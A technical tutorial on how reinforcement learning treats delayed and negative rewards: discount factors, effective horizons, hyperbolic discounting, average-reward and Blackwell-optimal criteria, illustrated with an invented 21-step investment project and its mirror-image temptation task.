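# How reinforcement learning handles delayed and negative rewards

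## What does it mean for a reward to be late or negative?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. Unlike a program in supervised learning, which studies examples labelled with the right answers, it isn't shown the correct action. It tries an action and receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in total.

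A reinforcement learning program tries to maximize its total reward over time. A reward can arrive long after the action that earned it, and a good course of action can bring only negative rewards for a while before it brings positive ones. People know both situations well (a degree costs years of fees before it raises anyone's salary), but a program that learns only from numbers has to use them to work out which actions led to which rewards.

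### The learning loop

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, describe the loop that most work in the field starts from. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the learner (most texts say "agent") observes a state $S_t$, which is a description of its current situation, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later the environment, meaning everything outside the learner, returns a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. Then the learner picks again. The full record of a run is a trajectory, which lists the first state and action and then every later reward, state and action in order.

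States and actions can be as complex as the designer likes, but the reward is a single number. In the chapter's example of a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make a useful chemical, the state is a list of sensor readings and ingredients, the action sets a target temperature and a stirring rate, and the reward is the rate at which the chemical is produced. The learner cannot change how the environment computes the reward, because that computation defines the task.

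A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the mathematical model of this loop. At its centre is a function that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ and reward $r$, given the current state $s$ and action $a$:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

It includes nothing from before the current state. Sutton and Barto treat this Markov property as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, meaning that the state has to contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If a project has twenty instalments, the state has to include how many the learner has already paid. The last component is the policy, which the learner changes as it learns. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the learner chooses action $a$ in state $s$.

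Negative rewards are common in reinforcement learning. A robot in a maze often gets −1 for every step until it escapes, so a faster escape gives a higher total reward. A robot that collects empty cans might get +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. An outcome with a negative reward is called aversive, a technical term that does not imply felt pain.

Late rewards are also common, and designers often make them late on purpose. For chess, Sutton and Barto advise rewarding only a win, since a learner that earned points for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. The drawback is that every move before the end of the game gets a reward of 0, so the learner receives no informative reward until the game is over.

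### A project that costs before it pays

A small invented task has both late and negative rewards. A project takes 21 steps. On each of the first 20, the learner either continues and receives a reward of −1, or quits. If it continues all 20 times, it receives +30 on the last step and the project ends. If it quits, it receives 0 from then on, and the negative rewards it has already received still count.

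Finishing therefore gives a total reward of −20 + 30 = +10, while never starting gives 0. Quitting after $k$ payments gives $-k$, so the worst outcome is quitting after 19. The best policy makes all 20 payments, even though they form a net-negative stretch (a run of steps whose rewards sum to less than zero).

Reversing every sign turns the investment into a temptation that gives +1 on each of 20 steps and then −30, for a total of −10. In this mirror task, the learner chooses only at the start, where it either declines and gets 0 or accepts and goes through all 21 steps. If it could still leave at any time, as in the investment, it would collect 20 and leave before the −30.

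### Return and value

The return, $G_t$, is the quantity that the learner tries to make large. In the simplest case it is the plain sum of the rewards after step $t$, up to a final step $T$:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \cdots + R_T$$

This suits episodic tasks, which end: a game of chess, a trip through a maze, the investment project. Continuing tasks, such as the control of an industrial process that runs without a break, have no final step, and there the plain sum can be infinite (+1 on every step is enough). The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay:

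$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.9, an endless series of rewards of 1 adds up to 10. Every reward counts in full when γ = 1. If γ is low enough, the reward of 30 at the end of the project no longer outweighs the negative rewards before it.

The discounted formula also works for episodic tasks if we treat the end of the episode as a state that leads only to itself and always gives a reward of 0. Under this convention, the learner receives 0 per step after the episode ends, so a negative reward means that a step, taken alone, is worse than having finished.

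Without such a fixed point, the sign of a reward would mean very little. Sutton and Barto cover this in two exercises. In a continuing task, adding the same constant $c$ to every reward raises the value of every state by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the best choices stay the same. In an episodic task, a long episode collects the constant more often than a short one, so the best choices can change. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the investment project, each payment costs 2, the payoff is 29, and finishing totals −11. Quitting at the start is still worth 0, so it becomes the best policy. The designer can also often choose the sign freely. To train a learner to balance a pole on a moving cart, the designer can give +1 for every step the pole stays up or, with discounting, −1 for every fall and 0 otherwise. Both schemes favour keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

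A return belongs to one trajectory. The value of a state is the return to expect from it, on average, if the learner follows policy π from there on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The value of an action, $q_\pi(s,a)$, is the same expectation with the first action fixed. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the advantage of an action as $q_\pi(s,a) - v_\pi(s)$, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

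The investment project shows how much reward and value can differ. Without discounting, the starting state has a value of 10 under a policy that always pays. The value is 11 after one payment, since 19 payments and the reward of 30 are still to come, and 30 after the twentieth. Each payment therefore brings a reward of −1 but moves the learner to a state worth 1 more than the last. If the policy instead tosses a fair coin before each payment and quits on tails, it completes the project about once in a million attempts, and the starting state's value is barely above −1. The project is the same under both policies, but the values differ because a state's value also depends on what the learner will do later.

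Values at neighbouring states are tied together. The value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions that the policy might choose and the ways in which the environment might respond. This is the Bellman equation:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\bigr]$$

Under the always-pay policy, the value at the start of the project is 10, which is the immediate reward of −1 plus the next state's value of 11. Much of reinforcement learning relies on this relation, because it lets a payoff 21 steps away affect the value of the first state through the states in between.

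A learner rarely knows the function $p$, so it has to estimate values from experience. In Monte Carlo estimation, the learner waits until a trajectory is complete, records the return that followed each state, and averages those returns over many trajectories. One finished project gives a sample return of +10 for the starting state.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the end. After every step it moves its estimate $V$ for the state just left a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the state just entered:

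$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,\bigr]$$

Each estimate therefore depends on the next one, so the estimate at the start of a project can only be as accurate as the later ones.

### Four questions behind one failure

If a trained learner quits the investment project at the first step, at least four different faults could be the cause, and fixing one may do nothing about the others. Discussions of delayed reward often treat quitting early as a single problem, perhaps a lack of patience.

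With γ = 1, the objective ranks the long project correctly, since finishing returns 10 and quitting returns 0. With γ low enough, the discounted sum for finishing drops below zero. Quitting is then the correct solution to the problem as the designer posed it, and a better learning method would only make the learner quit more reliably. In the mirror task, the same γ makes accepting look profitable. Leaving out the discount can also produce a bad ranking. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a maze robot earns +1 for escaping and 0 on all other steps, with no discount. The robot shows no improvement because a slow escape returns as much as a fast one.

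Even if the ranking is right, the learner still has to work out which actions caused the reward, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Suppose that on each of the project's first 20 steps the learner also picks a colour for a lamp, which affects nothing. The 30 then arrives after 20 payments and 20 colour choices. A single finished run can't show which of them mattered, and the reward directly after each payment was −1. With the same lamp in the mirror task, the −30 comes long after the acceptance that caused it and much closer to some harmless colour choice.

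A learner also has to reach the payoff, because no method can trace a reward that has never arrived. The coin-tossing policy reaches the reward of 30 once in 1,048,576 attempts on average, and every other attempt ends at zero or at a loss. Even perfect value estimates would not help this learner much at the start. Making the first payment and then going back to tossing coins is worth about −2, against 0 for quitting, so accurate estimates would favour quitting. Murphy points out that a correct reward function can still be hard to optimise if nearly every state and action gives zero reward and feedback comes only on the rare occasions when the learner achieves the goal. The investment project is harder still, since its steps give negative rewards. The mirror task hardly has this difficulty, because a learner that accepts even once will experience the harm unless the training run stops before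 step 21.

All of this assumes that a sum of rewards can represent what somebody wants. Imagine an investor who will never go more than 15 into debt. The project's running total falls to −20 before reaching +10. A different project that pays 10 at once has the same undiscounted return, but the investor does not consider the two equal. The designer can fix this case by adding a large penalty for the sixteenth payment, because the state already includes the number of payments made. It is much less obvious that such a fix exists for every goal a person might have.

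The usual framework assumes that some suitable reward exists. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, which *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* (Taha) dates to 2004, everything people mean by "goals and purposes" can be well understood as maximising the expected value of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of the three dogmas, while *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) tries to specify which requirements a goal has to meet for the hypothesis to hold.

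## How much is a late outcome worth under a fixed discount?

Under a fixed discount factor $\gamma$, a reward that arrives $k$ steps after the next one has the weight $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by only 1%, but a reward keeps 37% of its value after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

### The effective horizon

Adding up all the weights gives a rough measure of how far ahead a discounted learner looks. Call the sum $S = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots$. Multiplying it by γ produces the same series without its first term, so $S - \gamma S = 1$ and

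$$S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 20 steps at γ = 0.95. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that some planning programs search exactly that many steps ahead. The discount formula itself has no such cutoff. About 37% of the total weight lies beyond the horizon, so a large enough payoff there can still determine the choice.

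The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that γ is part of the objective, not the physical sampling interval. If an engineer makes a robot decide ten times a second instead of once and leaves γ at 0.99, the horizon shrinks from 100 seconds to 10. Keeping it at 100 seconds would require a γ of about 0.999.

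### The investment project under different discounts

In the investment project, the first payment has weight 1, the twentieth has weight $\gamma^{19}$, and the reward of 30 has weight $\gamma^{20}$. The 20 payments form a geometric series, so finishing the project is worth

$$30\gamma^{20} - \frac{1-\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma}$$

at the start. Quitting at once is worth 0 under every γ.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of the final reward | Value of finishing | Final reward needed to break even |
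|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | +10 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.82 | +6.3 | 22.3 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.36 | −2.1 | 35.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.12 | −5.1 | 72.3 |

The break-even point is near γ = 0.964, which corresponds to a horizon of about 28 steps. The horizon has to be longer than the run of payments. At γ = 0.95 both are 20 steps, and the project still loses because the early payments total 12.8 after discounting, while the later reward of 30 shrinks to 10.8.

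The best choice also changes along the way. With γ = 0.95, the learner should not start, but once it has received three of the negative rewards it should go on, because finishing from there is worth +0.9. These conclusions are consistent because the learner can no longer avoid those three negative rewards, and the reward of 30 is closer.

So the same project is the right choice at γ = 0.97 and the wrong one at γ = 0.96. This small difference matters more because designers mostly don't choose γ by asking how much a delay should reduce a reward's value. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), which compares how several fields treat delay, describes the discount factor in reinforcement learning as mostly a setting "chosen for computational convenience". According to *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020), a value of 0.99 is common practice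 for MuJoCo, a simulator of moving bodies that researchers often use for testing. Anyone who copies that value into a new task also sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

### Late harms

The same weights apply to negative outcomes. Suppose an action brings +10 now and −1000 five hundred steps later. At γ = 0.99, the harm is weighted by $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$ and counts as −6.6, so the action is worth +3.4 and the learner takes it. At γ = 0.991, the harm counts as −10.9, so the action is worth −0.9 and the learner doesn't take it.

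Making a delayed harm larger does little to offset the discount, because the harm's discounted value shrinks exponentially with delay. At γ = 0.99, a harm of 1000 outweighs an immediate gain of 10 only if it is at most 458 steps away. Increasing the harm to 10,000 extends that limit by only about 229 steps.

Some losses grow the longer they are postponed, as a debt does. Tannira and Bettencourt show that an agent maximizing discounted reward should postpone such a loss for as long as it grows more slowly than the discount shrinks it. If that is true at every step, the best policy under the discount is to postpone forever, which they call "ruinous". At γ = 0.99, this applies to any loss that grows by less than about 1% per step.

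In the examples so far, a higher γ has made the learner more prudent, but the best choice can flip more than once as γ rises. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small problem in which a learner takes an immediate 10 when γ is very low or very high, and the other branch when γ is in between. For a similar example, suppose the alternative to 10 now is +30 after ten steps followed by −30 after a hundred. At γ = 0.8, the +30 counts as only about 3, so the learner takes the 10. At γ = 0.95, the +30 counts as about 18 and the later harm as almost nothing, so the learner chooses the alternative. At γ = 0.999, both count nearly in full and almost cancel, so the immediate 10 is better again. In this problem, a designer who raises γ from 0.8 to 0.95 to encourage patience causes the learner to choose the branch with the later harm.

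### What could justify a discount?

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, trace the formula to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1937 discounted utility model, in which a person's future satisfactions count for less the later they come. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans studied which conditions on a person's preferences lead to a formula of this kind. The important condition is stationarity, which requires that if two plans start with the same outcome, removing it and moving everything else up by one period does not change which plan the person prefers.

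If value is a weighted sum of rewards, stationarity forces the weights to be exponential. Let $w_k$ be the weight of a reward after $k$ steps. A choice between a small reward at step $k$ and a larger one at step $k+1$ depends only on the ratio $w_{k+1}/w_k$. Stationarity requires the same choice for every $k$, so the ratio must be a constant $\gamma$, and the weights must be $1, \gamma, \gamma^2$ and so on. Impatience, a preference for having good things sooner, means that $\gamma$ is below 1.

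This is a claim about what somebody wants, and it is a fairly modest one. It rules out a plan that looks best today and no longer looks best tomorrow merely because a day has passed. It doesn't say what γ should be. A person with γ = 0.95 and a person with γ = 0.99 are equally consistent, and they disagree about the investment project. (People and animals often violate stationarity, which is one motive for the hyperbolic discounts that some researchers have tried instead.)

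A discount can also represent risk. Suppose later rewards count as much as earlier ones, but at each step the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$ and gives no further reward. The chance that it is still running after $k$ steps is $\gamma^k$, so the expected undiscounted reward from that step is $\gamma^k$ times its size. Fedus and colleagues write this as $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is a known and constant hazard rate. The effective horizon is then the average number of rewards the learner receives before the process ends.

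On this reading, γ = 0.95 means the investment project has a 5% chance of collapsing at every step and a 36% chance of ever delivering the reward of 30. Refusing the project is correct if it really is that fragile, but otherwise the learner is planning around a danger that doesn't exist. The interpretation fits the late harm badly. At γ = 0.99, it would mean a 99.3% chance that the process ends before the −1000 arrives, but the learner ceasing to run would not prevent the harm to the people affected. Risk of death also doesn't explain how impatient humans and animals are. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates one or two orders of magnitude below those measured.

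Another reason to discount is that the value of a unit of reward can change over time. With inflation, a fixed sum of money buys less later, so it makes sense to count it for less. Like the hazard, inflation is a fact about the world that a designer can check. The designer can also model either one directly, the hazard as a probability of ending and inflation as a shrinking reward, and use γ only for whatever impatience remains.

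The other standard reasons for discounting are mathematical. One is that it keeps the return finite. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size and γ is below 1, the return can't exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. That is a good reason to discount in a task with no end, but the return of a 21-step project is finite anyway. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that a task with a fixed last step needs no discount, and that leaving it out avoids a systematic bias towards short-term rewards.

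Discounting also makes the values easier to compute. Value iteration is a basic method for finding the best policy when the designer knows the environment's probabilities. It starts from any guess $V_0$ and repeatedly updates every state:

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V_i(s')\,\bigr]$$

If two guesses at the state values differ by at most $d$ in any state, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after one sweep, because both now contain the same rewards and the rest is multiplied by γ. Such an update is a contraction. It has exactly one solution, and repeated sweeps approach that solution from any starting point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes this convergence as geometric. Guaranteeing an error 100 times smaller takes about 90 sweeps at γ = 0.95 and about 460 at γ = 0.99.

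At γ = 1 the contraction argument fails, though the method may still work. In the investment project, the reward of 30 moves back by one state per sweep, and all the values are exact after 21 sweeps. A designer can't tell from either the contraction or the finite sum whether the project is worth doing.

### Training with a shorter horizon than the real one

A better practical argument for a low γ is that long returns are noisy, which matters even when the designer cares a great deal about the distant future. If each reward carries independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the discounted return has variance $\sigma^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is about $10\sigma^2$ at γ = 0.95, $50\sigma^2$ at 0.99 and $1000\sigma^2$ at 0.9995. A learner with little data may do better with a lower γ, even if that makes the objective slightly wrong, because it can estimate the return more accurately.

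Jiang and colleagues made this precise by separating two discount factors. The task's evaluation factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is used to judge the final policy, and the learner plans with a guidance factor γ. In their setting, the learner estimates the environment's probabilities from $n$ samples of each state-action pair, plans as if the estimates were exact, and then acts in the real environment.

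With γ = 0, bad estimates of what happens next can't harm the plan, because the learner just takes the largest immediate reward. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible set of transition probabilities, until nearly every policy is a candidate. With so many candidates and so little data, a poor policy can easily look best by luck. This is overfitting, the same problem as fitting a very flexible curve to a few points.

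For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss from planning this way is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of candidate policies. The part under the root comes from estimation error, which grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data. The part in brackets is the gap between the two effective horizons. It doesn't contain $n$, so planning at 0.95 when the task requires 0.99 leaves a gap of 80 steps however much data the learner has.

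They then generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and set the evaluation factor to 0.99. The best guidance factor was on average well below 0.99, and it rose as the learner received more trajectories. The result seems solid for problems of this kind, but every state and action had its own random reward, so the next few steps always offered something useful to learn. A single payoff after a long run of costs is a much harsher test of a short horizon. The theorem also assumes non-negative rewards, so it doesn't cover the investment project as it stands.

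Amit and colleagues found out what a lower γ does inside TD learning. Up to a rescaling of the rewards and of the learning rate, it is equivalent to keeping the full evaluation factor and adding a penalty of

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{2\gamma}\,V(s)^2$$

on each value estimate. The penalty pulls large estimates towards zero. That helps when they are large through noise, but in the investment project the largest values are the real ones, in the states just before the payoff.

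In their experiments on small grid worlds, the trick helped most when there was little data, when the data was spread evenly over the states, and when trajectories were slow to cover the range of states. In MuJoCo, they capped training at 200,000 steps and judged policies by undiscounted return. A γ of around 0.99 worked best after the full 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with less experience, though results varied considerably between tasks.

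Later work offers another defence of the low discount and a serious objection to it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that have only a fixed set of recorded data and can't try anything new. They proved that planning with $(1-\varepsilon)\gamma$ gives the same policy as planning with γ for the worst case in which, at each step, the environment has a chance ε of moving the learner to an arbitrary state. Lowering γ is therefore a way to be cautious about a model the learner can't check. In their analysis, the right ε shrinks as the data set grows.

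The objection is that this caution is applied in the wrong places. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) showed that lowering γ yields the same best policy as mixing the estimated probabilities with one fixed distribution, in the same proportion for every state and action. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 makes that proportion about 4%, which is like adding 42 invented outcomes for an action with 1,000 recorded ones, but less than half of one for an action with 10. A sensible correction would be strongest for the actions with the fewest records. The method therefore performs poorly when some actions have far more records than others.

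Rathnam and colleagues also note that designers of mobile health, medical and educational systems often plan with a reduced γ, or even γ = 0, particularly when they have little data. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the investment project is worth −1, and any treatment or exercise that is unpleasant today and useful next month also has a negative value.

More data reduces noise but not this bias. If the real objective is undiscounted, a learner trained at γ = 0.95 forgoes a return of 10. The natural response is to start with a low γ and raise it during training. Amit and colleagues trace this schedule to work from 1997.

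How high γ can be set depends on how noisy the return estimates are. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train an agent for 8 billion steps on NetHack, a very long dungeon game, with a reward for exploring new parts of the map. Performance improved steadily as they raised γ to 0.9995, a horizon of 2,000 steps, but collapsed above that, which they think is likely due to the growing variance of the return estimates. A successful human game lasts between 10,000 and 100,000 turns. Steps and turns don't match exactly in this setup, but at γ = 0.9995 a reward 10,000 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value.

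## What can replace a fixed discount?

Many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. No fixed γ can produce both choices, because together they violate stationarity, but hyperbolic discounting can. It gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ is positive, so the weight falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Fedus and colleagues, who use the $1 million example, cite evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way.

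### An unknown hazard

A fixed γ suits an agent that knows the constant hazard rate λ at which the process might end. In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out what follows if the agent doesn't know the rate, and Fedus and colleagues reproduce his derivation. For a given λ, the process is still running after $t$ steps with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. An agent that is unsure about λ has to average this over its beliefs $p(\lambda)$. Suppose those beliefs are exponential with mean $k$, so that low rates are the most likely. Then the average is

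$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{1/k+t} = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

The curve flattens because a process that has lasted a long time is probably a safe one. The curve's shape depends on what the agent believes about the hazard. Tannira and Bettencourt use a family of beliefs with mean $k$ and shape parameter $n$, which gives the weight $(1+kt/n)^{-n}$. This is the hyperbola at $n=1$, and it approaches the ordinary exponential as $n$ grows and the agent becomes surer of the hazard.

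With $k=0.1$, the 20 payments of the investment project count as 11.3 and the reward of 30 counts as 10, so starting now is worth about −1.3. If the agent plans to start 20 steps from now, the payments count as 5.2 and the reward as 6, so the project looks worth about +0.8. Any start at least six steps away looks worthwhile. But when the planned moment arrives, the agent applies the same weights, finds −1.3 again and puts the project off. It never starts, although at every step it would sign a contract that forced it to start later. Forcing it through the first two payments would solve the problem, because continuing from there is worth slightly more than quitting. An exponential learner can't get stuck this way, because its preferences are stationary.

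Sozou's derivation leads to the postponement only if the agent restarts the clock at every decision and ignores the evidence of its own survival. After $s$ steps without a disaster, Bayes' rule lowers the expected hazard from $k$ to $k/(1+ks)$. With $k=0.1$, the expected hazard is 0.033 after 20 steps, and starting the project is then worth about +2.5. An agent that updates like this would wait a while to see whether its surroundings were safe and then carry out its plan. Fedus and colleagues credit the economist Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that the exponential is the only consistent discount rule among those that restart the clock.

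### Building a hyperbola from exponentials

TD learning relies on the Bellman equation, which needs the same γ at every step. Hyperbolic weights have no such constant ratio, so a learner can't simply put them into the update. Fedus and colleagues avoided the difficulty with the identity

$$\frac{1}{1+kt} = \int_0^1 w(\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,d\gamma, \qquad w(\gamma)=\frac{1}{k}\,\gamma^{1/k-1}$$

A hyperbolic discount function is a weighted average of exponential ones, so the value of a fixed policy under hyperbolic discounting is the same weighted average of its values under each γ. The learner therefore keeps several value estimates, updates each by ordinary TD learning with its own γ, and takes their weighted sum. This sum approximates the exact average, which is an integral over γ. The largest γ has to stay far enough below 1 for learning to remain stable.

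In 2019 they tried this on Pathworld, an invented task in which the agent picks one of several paths. Path $i$ is $i^2$ steps long and has a reward of $i$ at the end, and each episode has its own hidden hazard. With the correct beliefs about the hazard, the combined estimate of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best single γ they tried. The advantage depended on those beliefs. When the agent expected a hazard half the true average, the error rose to 0.814, and when the hazards came from a uniform distribution, the hyperbola's error was 0.235, close to the 0.266 of a well-chosen γ. Pathworld also has only one decision, so the agent has no chance to go back on a plan.

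They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong program for learning Atari video games. The hyperbolic version beat the original on 14 of 19 games. A control version, which learned the same set of value estimates but chose its actions with one fixed γ, did nearly as well. Choosing actions hyperbolically therefore explains little of the gain, which came from learning to predict over many horizons at once.

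A hyperbola is of no use in a task without an end, because its weights fall so slowly that their sum is infinite.

### Average reward

For endless tasks, a designer can drop the discount and maximise the average reward per step:

$$\bar r(\pi) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\right]$$

If the investment project restarts each time it ends, a learner that always finishes earns 10 every 21 steps, or about 0.48 per step, while one that quits earns 0. A learner with γ = 0.95 still refuses to make the first payment, so it gives up 10 in every round. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) recommends using average reward per step for tasks like this, in which a good policy keeps returning to the same states.

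Values need a new definition, since an undiscounted sum over an endless task can be infinite. R-learning, which Anton Schwartz proposed in 1993, compares each reward with the current estimate of the average. In TD form, the error that drives learning becomes

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} - \bar r + V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

In the repeated project, each payment now counts as −1.48 and the final reward as 29.52, so the total over a round is zero. The subtraction accounts for the time the learner spends. If another activity gave a reward of 0.5 per step, the project would no longer be worth doing, even though its total reward before the subtraction is positive.

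Anything that happens only once has no effect on the long-run average. If the investment project comes up a single time and every later reward is 0, finishing and quitting both average 0, even if the agent quits after 19 payments or loses a million on the way. The same is true of all transient states, which a policy visits a limited number of times and then leaves for good. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) notes that, under the usual assumptions, the average doesn't depend on the starting state and carries no information about which states are better than others. For a one-off net-negative stretch, the average is therefore worse than a low γ, which at least gives the losses some weight.

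### Bias and Blackwell optimality

The standard repair is to use the average first and then break ties by what happens on the way. The bias of a state is the total amount by which the rewards from there on exceed the average:

$$h_\pi(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(R_t-\bar r(\pi)\bigr)\,\middle|\,S_0=s\right]$$

If a policy cycles, these sums keep oscillating, so its bias is the limit of their running average. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among policies with the highest average reward. In the one-off project, finishing has a bias of +10, quitting at once 0, and quitting after 19 payments −19, so the learner finishes. In the mirror task, accepting has a bias of −10 and declining has 0.

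Discounted values show where this ordering comes from. For a fixed policy in a task with finitely many states,

$$v_\pi^\gamma(s) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + h_\pi(s) + \varepsilon(\gamma)$$

where the last term vanishes as γ approaches 1. The first term grows without limit, so close to 1 any difference in averages decides the matter. If the averages are equal, the bias decides. A Blackwell-optimal policy is one that stays optimal for every γ between some critical value and 1, so it also settles any ties that remain after the bias. Borrowing 1 now and repaying 1 on the next step has the same average and bias as doing nothing, but its discounted value is $1-\gamma$. Since this is positive for every γ below 1, the Blackwell-optimal choice is to borrow.

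For the investment project, the critical value is the break-even point of about 0.964. For a project with 200 payments and a final reward of 300, it would be about 0.996. A designer who doesn't know the length of the projects in a task can't know how high γ has to be, and setting it very close to 1 makes most algorithms unstable. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives both reasons against just raising γ to reach the Blackwell-optimal policy. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the point about the critical value and adds that raising γ works best when the right action is much better than the alternatives.

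### Is discounting compatible with function approximation?

Naik and colleagues also make a more basic objection. Large systems can't store a separate choice for every state, so they use function approximation, in which a formula with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, covers all states. Under discounting, an optimal policy is usually defined as one that achieves the highest value in every state at once. A table of choices can always represent such a policy, but a restricted formula often can't. One policy it can represent may be better than another in some states and worse in others, so the definition doesn't determine which is better overall.

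One could rank policies by a weighted average of their values over states. If the weights are the long-run fractions of time $d_\pi(s)$ that the policy spends in each state, then the expected reward on every future step is $\bar r(\pi)$, and

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,v_\pi^\gamma(s) = \bar r(\pi)\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

This ranks policies by their average reward, whatever γ is. Ordinary discounted algorithms don't necessarily maximise that average, because they choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state. In an example from the same work, a learner repeatedly chooses between +1 immediately and +2 after five steps, and with a low γ it takes the +1 every time.

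The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the choice of weights. Weighting by the starting states would also give a definite ranking. Naik and colleagues reject it because a learner that runs for ever may never return to those states. That is reasonable for their examples, such as routing internet packets or cooling a data centre. It is much less reasonable for a learner that faces a project with large negative rewards or an irreversible loss only once, because long-run weights leave out the states on the way to that outcome.

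The average reward has also proved useful inside discounted algorithms. At γ = 0.999, every state in the repeated project has a value near 476, while the differences that decide between actions are below 30. Subtracting the average from each reward, a method called reward centering, removes that large shared part. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested reward centering on endless versions of simulated robot tasks and Atari games, and found that it improved several well-known algorithms and did better than two other ways of centering. However, *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports that performance with centered rewards still declined in some tasks when γ was large. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that theorists have made significant progress on efficient average-reward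 algorithms, but that many fundamental questions about learning from limited data are still open.

### Discounts that depend on the transition

A designer can also let the discount vary from one transition to another. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) replaces the constant with a function $\gamma(s,a,s')$ of the state, the action and the next state. A reward's weight is then the product of the discounts on all the transitions before it. Setting the discount to 0 on the last transition of an episode gives all later rewards zero weight, so the learner can go straight to a new start state without a special end state.

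For the investment project, the designer could set γ = 1 on every transition within the project and 0.95 elsewhere. Finishing is then worth the full +10. This requires the designer to know where the long projects are. A badly placed discount can also hide a penalty. In the mirror task, a discount of 0 just before the −30 would make accepting look worth +20.

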